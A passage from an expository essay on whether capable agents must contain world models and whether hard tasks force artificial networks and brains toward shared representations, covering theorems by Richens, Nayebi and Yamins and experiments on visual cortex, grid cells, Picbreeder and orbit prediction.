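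Conant and Ashby prove this by contradiction. If a regulator with the lowest possible entropy sometimes met the same event with two responses that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy further, which is impossible. So all of its responses to a given event lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always using one of them. The simplest successful regulator therefore has a fixed response to each event, *r* = *h*(*s*). Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because *h* maps the system's actions to the regulator's. They concluded that making models is compulsory rather than optional, and that a brain must model its environment in so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently.

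But a fixed response need not contain any information. A night watchman who always keeps the gate locked gets the same outcome whoever turns up, because nobody comes in. His *h* is constant, so it carries no information about the visitors, yet by the 1970 definition he is a model of them. The measure of success is also odd, because it rewards steady outcomes rather than good ones. A control tower under which every aircraft crashed would have a perfect score. Conant and Ashby also conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper.

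### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

A better theorem needs tasks at which the night watchman would fail. Richens, Abel and colleagues get such tasks in *General agents contain world models* (2025) by considering an agent that accepts many different goals. Its environment has a finite number of states, and each action *a* in a state *s* leads to a next state *s*′ with some fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

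Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Here δ is an upper limit on the agent's regret, the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

They prove that anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on some pushes and not on others:

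1. The observer asks the robot to push the door ten times and gives it a choice of targets. Either the door must open at most *r* times, or it must open more than *r* times. The robot's first move commits it to one target.
2. The observer repeats the request for every *r* from 0 to 10.
3. When *r* is small, the robot aims for "more than *r*". At some value it switches to "at most *r*", and that value is the median number of openings in ten pushes.

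If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, "more than 6" succeeds with probability 0.65 and "at most 7" with probability 0.62, so an optimal robot switches at 7. The observer can conclude from this, without seeing the door, that it opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range would be one percentage point wide. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

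In general, if *n* is the greatest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in a row, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and a δ of 0.1, this comes to 0.24 when *n* is 11, 0.075 when *n* is 101 and 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. Longer goals matter more than a better success rate. An agent with only half the best possible success rate on goals of 1,001 steps still gives the probability to within about 0.03. The main exception is rare events, which an agent can ignore without much loss.

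At the other extreme, an agent that cares only about the next step needs no world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state. Randomness makes the recovered model less precise, but the agent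 must still learn about its environment.

These results depend on the agent having many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much an agent with only one goal must know. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5^20 possible policies that pick one action per state. To someone who knows nothing about the environment, each is equally likely to be the best. Learning which one is best therefore gives log₂(5^20), or about 46, bits of information about the environment. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits is a very partial model. The figure is the same for every reward function that distinguishes between states, although different rewards make different facts useful. A specialist can thus succeed with a much less complete model than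 a generalist needs, and we could infer little about McCarthy's Martian from these theorems unless its goals were as broad as a human's.

### The betting lemma

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the argument from an agent's choices to its memory. Engineers had long known that an agent can act optimally by tracking how likely each hidden state of the world is. Nayebi asks whether an agent needs such a memory to act optimally.

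The proofs all rest on a simple fact about betting. An agent must bet either that an event will happen or that it will not. Let *m*, the margin, be the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet wins with probability ½ + *m* and the worse one with probability ½ − *m*. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, its chance of winning is

(1 − *w*)(½ + *m*) + *w*(½ − *m*) = ½ + *m* − 2*mw*.

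The best possible chance is ½ + *m*, so the agent loses 2*mw* of it. Dividing the loss by the best possible chance gives the regret:

regret = 2*mw* / (½ + *m*) = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

If an event happens 80 per cent of the time, then *m* is 0.3, and 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*) is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An agent that always bets against the event wins 20 per cent of the time when it could have won 80 per cent, so it loses three-quarters of its possible wins. Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can bet on the less likely outcome. If its regret is at most 0.05, it can do so at most 0.05/0.75 of the time, or about 6.7 per cent.

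The ceiling no longer limits the agent's errors when the odds are nearly even. For an event with a 51 per cent chance, 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*) is only about 0.04, so an agent could bet the wrong way every time and still keep its regret below 0.05. The tests are also no use if nearly all the events on the list happen, because an agent can then do well by always betting yes, as in the night watchman example. Nayebi therefore requires a fair number of tests where yes is clearly the better bet, and a fair number where no is.

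The lemma, applied to the either-or goals that Richens and colleagues used, recovers the transition probabilities from a weaker assumption, that the agent's regret is low on average rather than on every goal. The conclusion is also weaker. In the 2025 theorem, the error goes to zero as the goals get longer, even if the agent's failure rate stays the same. Nayebi's bound contains a term proportional to the average regret that remains however long the goals get, because an agent with low average regret may know nothing about a few parts of its world.

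### What memory must keep apart

Memory matters when the agent cannot see everything relevant. For example, a robot might be in a building with two corridors that look exactly alike. The door at the end of the east corridor opens 80 per cent of the time, and the one at the end of the west corridor 20 per cent. The robot can't tell which corridor it is in from what it sees now, but it could tell from the turns it took earlier. Nayebi calls the full record of past observations and actions a history. A memory is any rule that converts histories into internal states, and the agent's bets can depend on a history only through the resulting state.

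Suppose the robot's memory is in the same state in both corridors. Then it must bet the same way in both. If it bets with probability *q* that the door will open, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q* in the east corridor and *q* in the west. These add up to 1 whatever *q* is, so the robot is wrong half the time on average, even if it tosses a coin to choose its bet. Its average regret is therefore half of 0.75, or 0.375.

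Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this. If a fraction *f* of the tests catch the agent confusing two histories that call for opposite bets, with a margin of at least 0.3 each way, its average regret is at least 0.375 × *f*. An agent with a regret of 0.05 can therefore be caught out in this way on at most about 13 per cent of the tests. As its regret falls towards zero, so does the confusion. (In another corollary, Nayebi compares some of the memories that tasks force on an agent to emotions.)

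Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove something similar about agents that act instead of placing bets. Their agent is in one of several possible worlds and must learn which from experience. If two worlds require incompatible actions at a point that every good policy is likely to reach, the memory of any nearly optimal agent must tend to differ between the worlds at that point. If a single action is good enough in both, the agent need not tell the worlds apart, even if they work quite differently. Yamin and colleagues add that a memory that distinguishes two worlds may still not contain enough to predict what happens in either.

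### When two memories translate into each other

These results concern one agent at a time. Nayebi's Corollary 5 compares two, so it bears most directly on McCarthy's human and Martian. Give both the same tests, and for each history write down the correct confident answer to every test. The answer is "yes" if the event's probability is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and "too close to call" in between, where γ is a margin fixed in advance. Call this list of answers the history's profile. The corollary has three conditions:

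- Each agent's average regret on the tests goes to zero.
- Each memory is minimal, in the sense that two histories with the same profile leave it in the same state.
- Whenever two histories have different profiles, some of the tests call for opposite confident bets.

Under these conditions, the two agents' memories are the same except for their labels. Minimality means that the profile determines the memory state. By the memory theorem, the memory state also determines the profile, because an agent with vanishing regret cannot confuse histories that call for opposite bets. The profiles are the same for both agents, so the Martian's memory state determines the human's, and vice versa.

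The conditions are more demanding than they look, because the exact match holds only where two kinds of close call don't occur. Let γ be 0.3, and suppose that an event has an 85 per cent chance after one history and a 60 per cent chance after another. The profiles differ, but the same bet is right both times, so this test doesn't force an agent to tell the histories apart. The third condition then fails unless another test separates them. Now suppose instead that the chances are 55 and 45 per cent and the histories are otherwise alike. Both are too close to call, so a minimal memory merges them. The agent must then do slightly worse than it could after at least one of them, so its regret can't go to zero.

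Real agents are also unlikely to be minimal. People remember the colour of a door long after it has stopped mattering, and a large neural network can store far more than its tasks require. Half of the proof still holds without minimality. Each agent's memory still determines the profile, so two successful agents must share a core of distinctions. But each can add any number of its own, so their full memories need no longer translate into each other. This fits McCarthy's footnote quite well, since he wrote only that the problems "substantially" determine the structure.

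### Knowledge that success does not require

The size of the shared core depends on the tests. Nayebi says explicitly that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction its goals never test. If the two doors in the robot's building opened equally often, the robot would not need to remember its turns. McCarthy's claim allows for this, since he spoke of similar structures for similar problems. But two agents in the same surroundings can face different tests because they want different things.

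Even perfect betting doesn't reveal much of what an agent knows. Suppose a machine prints either endless 0s or endless 1s, and 0s are more likely. The best even-money bet on every future event is the same whether the probability of 0s is 0.6 or 0.9. An agent that is nearly certain of 0s would therefore have the same betting record as one that only slightly expects them. Nayebi proves that this can happen in general when the agent makes only one even-money bet on each event.

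An observer can recover the exact probability with a different kind of bet. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the observer varies that chance until the agent switches. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). For an agent with no regret, ten lotteries keep the typical error within 0.05, while a single lottery shows only which side of one half the probability is on. Many everyday choices also depend on the exact probability, because the stakes are rarely equal. Whether an umbrella is worth carrying depends on how likely rain is, not just on whether rain is more likely than not. An intelligent Martian would probably need graded expectations for the same reason.

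Counterfactual knowledge, meaning knowledge of what would have happened if one had acted differently, is harder to derive from these theorems. Nayebi's proof compares two worlds, which can be pictured as two lamps, each with a left and a right button. In the first world, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, whichever button the agent presses. In the second, the coin toss decides which button works each time. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both worlds, so an agent can know the exact odds for each button without knowing which world it is in. Suppose it presses the left button and the lamp lights. The right button would also have worked in the first world, but not in the second. People rely on such judgements when they blame someone or regret a choice, so an agent could do very well on Nayebi's tests and still lack a considerable part of human thought.

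### Is the model part of the agent?

All these theorems are about information, and they put few limits on how an agent stores or uses it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem. The translation in Corollary 5 can be any one-to-one rule, however complicated, so a memory that kept everything in cipher would count as matching one that kept it in plain form. By this standard, the clock and pizza methods of modular addition could differ at every step and still count as equivalent.

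For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set a stricter standard in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They point out that a program could use a table of move sequences to predict every position in noughts and crosses, but that it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game. On their definition, a network contains a world model only if some simple function, such as a linear one, can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. They call the model learned only if no equally simple function can read that state directly from the input. Neither Nayebi's theorems nor those of Richens and colleagues guarantee that a competent agent will meet this standard.

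A rival view is that a model need not be a separate part of the agent. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) wrote *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* to explain robots and simulated creatures that carry out tasks with no apparent model. They argue that a model depends partly on how an observer chooses to interpret the agent, as in Dennett's account of belief. For example, a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The observer picks a set of acceptable combinations of thermostat state and room temperature, such that no combination in the set leads to one outside it. While the heating is on, the observer says the thermostat believes the room is at one of the temperatures that the set pairs with "on". Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs ascribed in this way always change consistently, meaning that a new belief never rules out anything that the old belief and the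 latest reading leave possible. Every successful regulator has a model in this sense, including those that Conant and Ashby had to set aside as too complex.

However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, but it has only one state, so the belief that an observer ascribes to it can never change. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, so having a model in their sense is not evidence of a humanlike intellect.

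Their argument does not, however, reduce the other theorems to interpretation. To credit a doorstop with beliefs about the door, the observer must already know how the door behaves. In the case of the robot and the sticky door, the observer doesn't know the probability at first and learns it from the robot's choices, given only that the robot is competent. No observer could learn it from a doorstop, so the robot must contain information that the doorstop lacks.

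McCarthy could also answer the enormous table example, since he counted limits on memory and computing power as part of a problem. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so a table with an entry for each would soon outgrow any physical memory. An agent competent at all of them has to choose its actions using a much more compact procedure, but these theorems do not limit how many different procedures of that kind would work.

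## Why hard tasks leave few solutions: artificial networks compared with brains

The theorems about competent agents establish that an agent needs certain information, but not which procedures it must use. McCarthy went further and expected machines and Martians to share methods as well as information. Their methods might be similar because, as the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle because the range of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows.

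A network that only has to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background could look for a corner, measure a width or count dark pixels. A network that must sort real photographs into 1,000 kinds of object has far fewer options, because most such tricks fail as soon as an object turns, moves further away or stands in front of something else.

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. A therefore can't have more solutions than B, which is why they describe the principle as a tautology. But the definition leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. For example, neither chess nor face recognition is harder than the other, because a chess program can't recognise faces and a face recogniser can't play chess.

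Fewer solutions are also not necessarily more alike. A traveller on foot can cross a river by swimming, rowing, taking a ferry or walking over a bridge. Someone with a loaded lorry can use only the ferry or the bridge, which have very little in common. It is a tautology that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but we need evidence or a further argument to show that those solutions are more alike.

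Cao and Yamins also accept that some features of a brain may be accidents of history. Its ancestors' genes may have allowed no alternative, or only one of several workable designs may have happened to arise. They expect artificial networks to resemble brains only where the animal's task was demanding enough to rule out other designs. Their example of a demanding task producing similar solutions is fins, which evolved separately in several lineages.

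### Networks that predict the visual cortex

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that an artificial network could predict the activity of cells in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), although nobody had trained it on brain data. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain this surprising result. In monkeys and humans, signals from the eyes pass through a series of brain areas, with V1 near the start, then V4, and IT near the end. Cells in V1 respond to edges at particular angles, and cells in IT help the animal recognise whole objects.

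Researchers still follow much the same procedure. They train a network to recognise objects, then show the same pictures to the network and to an animal or a person. For each brain cell, they find the weighted sum of one layer's units that best predicts its response. Late layers best predict IT, middle layers V4, and early layers V1. According to Cao and Yamins, these networks were by far the best models of every measured area along this route. They predicted IT better than an idealised model that was given the correct category of every picture, so shared information about category can't fully explain the match.

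Networks with random weights often predict brain activity better than chance, so part of the match exists before any training. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variation in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex than untrained ones. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124 per cent. Training on photographs had apparently produced many of the right features, but in different proportions from the brain's.

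If the contravariance principle is right, networks should become more brain-like as they get better at the task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, rise with accuracy at recognising objects but level off among the most accurate networks. One study that used another measure found that more complex networks resembled human brain activity less. These results count against the principle only if the networks are still improving at the task the brain performs. They may not be, since classifying the last few photographs correctly can depend on telling similar breeds of dog apart, which monkeys don't need to do.

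*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) gives better support. It splits each network's activity into many dimensions and scores each one on how well other networks share it and how well it matches human brain scans. The dimensions that networks share with each other tend to be the ones they share with the brain. This held in every layer, network and person, and it still held when the researchers paired dimensions one to one instead of fitting weighted sums. A simulation confirmed that the two scores need not rise together. Each network thus shares a core of dimensions with the brain and also has some of its own that the brain lacks.

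However, a network that predicts brain activity well may not resemble the brain. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined which visual features drive the predictions of IT in Brain-Score, and concluded that how well a network predicts IT is a poor measure of how closely it resembles IT. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the brain circuit. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, adds that very different networks get similar scores. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a stricter standard, under which a model's behaviour and internal activity may differ from a brain's by no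 more than those of two individuals differ from each other.

### Why matching layers need matching units

The usual method looks for a linear match. Let *z* be the list of totals in a layer, before each unit passes its total through a curve. Networks A and B match linearly at that layer if, for every input,

*z*_B = *T z*_A + *a*,

where *T* is a fixed table of weights that loses no information and *a* is a fixed list of constants. A unit-by-unit match is stricter. Each unit in A must have its own counterpart in B whose total is the same up to a constant factor.

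Two networks can have a linear match without matching unit by unit. Suppose network A stores the temperatures of two rooms, and network B stores their sum and difference. Each pair of numbers can be converted linearly into the other, but neither of B's units corresponds to a single room.

The two networks' layers match perfectly before the units apply their curves, but not afterwards. Suppose each unit outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Room 2 stays at 2 degrees while room 1 warms from −1 to 0 to 1. Network A's unit for room 1 outputs 0, 0 and 1. In network B, the sum unit outputs 1, 2 and 3, and the difference unit (room 1 minus room 2) outputs 0 throughout. Any weighted sum of B's outputs therefore changes in equal steps, but A's output does not, so no linear conversion can turn B's outputs into A's.

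Yamins and Nayebi (2026) reverse this reasoning in *Contravariance Theory*. If two networks match linearly at two consecutive layers, the bends must occur in the same places, so the units that cause them must correspond one to one. Yamins and Nayebi prove this for the kind of unit in the example and for a smoothed version of it.

The theorem covers only units that the task uses. A unit of the bent kind qualifies if some inputs take its total above zero and others take it below, the next layer uses its output, and no other unit bends in exactly the same place. A unit whose total is always positive just passes it on, and one whose total is always negative outputs zero, so neither has a bend to compare.

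Let *m* be the smallest number of used units in the layer with which any network of the same general design can do the task to the required accuracy. Let *d* be the layer's width, the number of units it has. Then

matched share of A's units ≥ *m*/*d*.

If a layer has 768 units and the task requires at least 600 of them, at least 78% of the units must have a counterpart in the other network. If the task requires only 50, the guarantee falls to 7%. The theorem therefore expresses difficulty as a number that researchers could in principle measure. This improves on the informal definition, which gives no way to tell whether chess is harder than face recognition.

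Yamins and Nayebi have not measured *m* for any real task. They suspect that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high, partly because large language models keep improving as their makers add units. This evidence is indirect, because extra units might help by making training easier rather than because the task requires them. Without a measurement, a defender of the principle can explain any mismatch by saying the task was too easy, so the principle is hard to test for now.

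Even so, the theorem is more informative about procedures than Nayebi's earlier corollary, which allowed any one-to-one translation between two minimal memories, however complicated. It also helps to show where to look for matching units. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that two transformers can match linearly in this stream without any match between its individual units, because no unit there applies its own nonlinear function. The theorem does cover the units within each layer that apply such a function. That may be why an earlier study, which examined the residual stream, found few matching units in image-recognising transformers.

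### From the last layer back to the first

A linear match at two neighbouring layers is a strong assumption. Yamins and Nayebi's other main theorem assumes a match only at the last layer and shows how that match extends back through the earlier ones.

Income tax shows how this works. Suppose people pay 20 per cent on income above 10,000 and 40 per cent on income above 40,000. The total is

0.2 × max(income − 10,000, 0) + 0.2 × max(income − 40,000, 0).

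Anyone who knows the total tax for every income can find both thresholds, because the rate changes at each one. So two tax offices that charge the same tax on every income must use the same thresholds, unless one has pointless rules that cancel out, such as a 5 per cent surcharge on income above 25,000 and an equal refund on the same income.

Each total in a network's layer is also a sum of bent quantities, which come from the units of the layer before. If two networks agree on the sums and neither has pointless units, they must usually agree on the units that produced those sums. The earlier layers then match, and the same argument applies to the layer before them. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It needs three assumptions, each of which could fail in practice.

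The networks must be minimal, meaning that no units in a layer duplicate or cancel one another. Nobody knows how close large networks or brains are to being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy.

The weights must not be exceptional. A network could contain, at any depth, a group of layers that transforms a signal and then transforms it back, leaving it unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi prove that minimality excludes most of these arrangements and that the rest are vanishingly rare among all possible weights. But training doesn't pick weights at random. In the networks that learned modular addition, for example, every unit settled on a single frequency, which would almost never happen with random weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptional weights, but they leave the question open.

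Finally, the last layers must match to begin with, and giving the same answers doesn't guarantee that. Suppose two networks label every photograph correctly, but one gives the correct label nearly all the probability and the other gives it only slightly more than the next most likely label. Their scores for the other labels may have no simple relation, so their last layers need not match linearly. For a brain, it isn't clear what should count as the last layer.

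A version of the theorem for near-matches shows how much precision it demands. Let *e* be the size of the mismatch at the last layer, and suppose that a mismatch can grow by a factor *L* with each layer one goes back. After *k* layers, the share of units that match to an accuracy of θ is at least

1 − *e*²*L*^(2*k*) / ((1 − θ)²*d*).

If *L* is 2, θ is 0.9 and *d* is 768, then *e* must be no more than about 0.04 to guarantee a matched share of 0.78 five layers back, and no more than about 0.0013 to guarantee it ten layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated *L* for real networks, so the guarantee may or may not be useful for a deep one.

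Experiments show the kind of pattern expected. Imran Thobani and colleagues (2025), whose result Yamins and Nayebi reproduce, compared image networks that had the same design but started from different random weights. The networks were close to a linear match before each layer's nonlinear step and much further apart after it, and the next layer's weights brought them back together. Yamins and Nayebi also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that tested the principle more directly by varying task difficulty. On harder tasks, networks with different starting weights ended up with more similar patterns of activity over time, although their weights became more different. Many settings of the weights can carry out the same procedure, so this is what one would expect if harder tasks limit which procedures work but not which weights carry them out.

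### When the measures disagree

All these comparisons depend on how researchers measure similarity. Besides fitting weighted sums, they often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), in which they record how similarly each system responds to the two pictures in every pair, then compare the two systems' tables of results. A related measure, CKA, does much the same after centring the data.

Soni and colleagues (2024) compared these measures across a large collection of networks and found that conclusions about how closely networks resemble the brain depend strongly on the measure used. Yamins and Nayebi report that the networks' scores correlate at 0.73 between fitted sums and RSA, 0.67 between fitted sums and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. A correlation of 0.73 means that one score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The lowest figure is odd because The Transmitter's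 *Mind over metrics* describes RSA and CKA as essentially identical, so details such as centring evidently matter a great deal.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that their theorems never guaranteed agreement on RSA or CKA. If someone copied one unit of a network a hundred times, a weighted sum could ignore the copies, but the copied unit would dominate the table of similarities. Electrodes that sampled one type of brain cell too often would have the same effect. If the networks in the collection contained many redundant units, the collection was outside the theory's conditions, but nobody has shown that redundancy caused the disagreement. Uneven sampling also remains possible, and it would be a fault in the experiment rather than a real difference between the networks, as redundant units would be.

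The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, fitted sums should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found the reverse. Yamins and Nayebi object that many of the networks tested had random weights and performed badly, so the task had not constrained them. The objection is fair, but nobody has yet run the test on competent networks alone, and Yamins and Nayebi's suggestion that the choice of measure is "a bit moot" seems premature. RSA has problems even between competent systems. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems that classify objects can easily get high RSA scores, and contrasts networks' high scores with their failure to reproduce most psychological experiments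 on vision.

### Different tasks in the same world

Contravariance concerns systems that share a task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further and proposed that networks converge on one statistical model of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They extended the argument to brains, writing that brains and artificial networks face the same fundamental problem of finding the structure in images, text and sounds. This is very close to McCarthy's reason for expecting a Martian to think like a human.

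The main evidence from Huh and colleagues was that the overlap between networks' nearest neighbours grows with the networks' ability. To measure this overlap, a researcher takes a set of captioned pictures and finds which pictures an image network represents most similarly to a given one. The researcher then finds which captions a language network represents most similarly to that picture's caption. If both networks put the wolf next to the dog and the fox, they share those neighbours.

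Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best result, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and used the shuffled scores as a baseline. The rise in similarity with size then largely disappeared on measures of overall shape, including CKA. The overlap between neighbours remained, even between pictures and text, but the agreement about distances to those neighbours did not. Two networks could both place the wolf next to the dog, but at different distances.

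This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can remove the trend in overall likeness, so the loss of that trend doesn't prove that the networks fail to converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that survive the correction and those that don't differ in what they compare as well as in scale. So it is too early to conclude that only local structure converges.

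Researchers also disagree about what the convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because networks may also pick up the same chance correlations.

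The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi don't apply to these comparisons, because a network that labels pictures and one that predicts words have different tasks and no common last layer. Yamins and Nayebi expect such networks to resemble each other much less than networks that share a task. A modest overlap between picture and text networks is compatible with their theory but does little to confirm it, especially since people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

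### Grid cells that come and go

As a rat explores a room, some cells in its brain fire at regularly spaced points that form a triangular grid across the floor. Many neuroscientists think that these grid cells help the rat keep track of its position from its own movements, a skill known as path integration. In 2018 researchers trained artificial networks on path integration and found units that fired in similar grids. Training on the task seemed to have reproduced the brain's solution.

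Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). According to *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), they trained hundreds of networks on the task, and most did not form grid cells. Grids appeared only with particular settings and a particular way of encoding position in the network's target output. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported that the grids depended on technical settings. Grids became pervasive with larger training steps and no cap on them, but these grids had four-sided cells, unlike the rat's.

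Later work partly restored the original idea. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews several models designed to find an efficient code for position, one that makes good use of a limited number of cells. Efficiency alone produces triangular grids, but they point in different directions. If the network must also path-integrate, the grids line up as they do in the brain. But none of these networks seems to use the mechanism neuroscientists had proposed for the rat, in which some cells respond to a combination of position and direction.

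The 2022 networks did not meet the theory's assumptions. Networks that must produce different codes for position have different last layers, and so in effect different tasks. Nothing forced the networks to be minimal either. The later results fit the theory better, since requiring efficiency pushes a network towards a minimal solution. But they also show that "finding one's way" is too loose a description of a problem to determine its solution. McCarthy's Martian might have no grid cells and still navigate as well as a rat, if it had enough brain cells not to need an efficient solution.

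### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a striking difference between two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the picture. Because each hidden unit also has a value at every point, the researchers could display these values as an image and see how the network builds up the skull.

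One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program altered the networks behind them to make the next generation. This process led to a picture of a skull, though nobody had set out to breed one. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of that network, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull. The picture it produced looks identical to the original.

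In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units handle features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network is disorganized internally and becomes symmetric only at the output, and changing its weights distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of units, in case the order was spread across several of them, and found the same disorder.

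Here the networks do match almost perfectly at the last layer, but the match doesn't extend to the earlier layers. However, the theory's other assumptions don't hold in this case. Drawing one fixed picture is an easy task by Cao and Yamins's standard, and the trained network isn't minimal, because it contains far more distinct patterns than it needs. Some of Picbreeder's units also use functions, such as sine waves, that the main theorems don't cover.

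The experiment therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it raises doubts about how often the theory applies. Ordinary training did not make this network minimal, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese and got 10 instead of 9 in all three. It apparently had more than one mechanism for the same sum. However, Feucht and colleagues found a shared adding mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which is the kind of reuse that the skull network lacked. The contravariance principle would predict a difference in this direction, because language is a much harder task than drawing a skull.

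### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

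If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a little further training to work out the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when it was applied to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

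Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to continue games almost always chose legal moves. When one was trained further to reconstruct the board, its board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with Nayebi's theorems, since continuing a game had mainly tested the network's knowledge of legal moves.

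Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with the orbits to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and it could not have worked out the force without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

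The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100 positions, it represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. On a scale where 1 means that a linear formula can read a quantity exactly from the network's activity, the ellipse scored 0.998 and the force about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the force scored 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. The network with the longer memory predicted better because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

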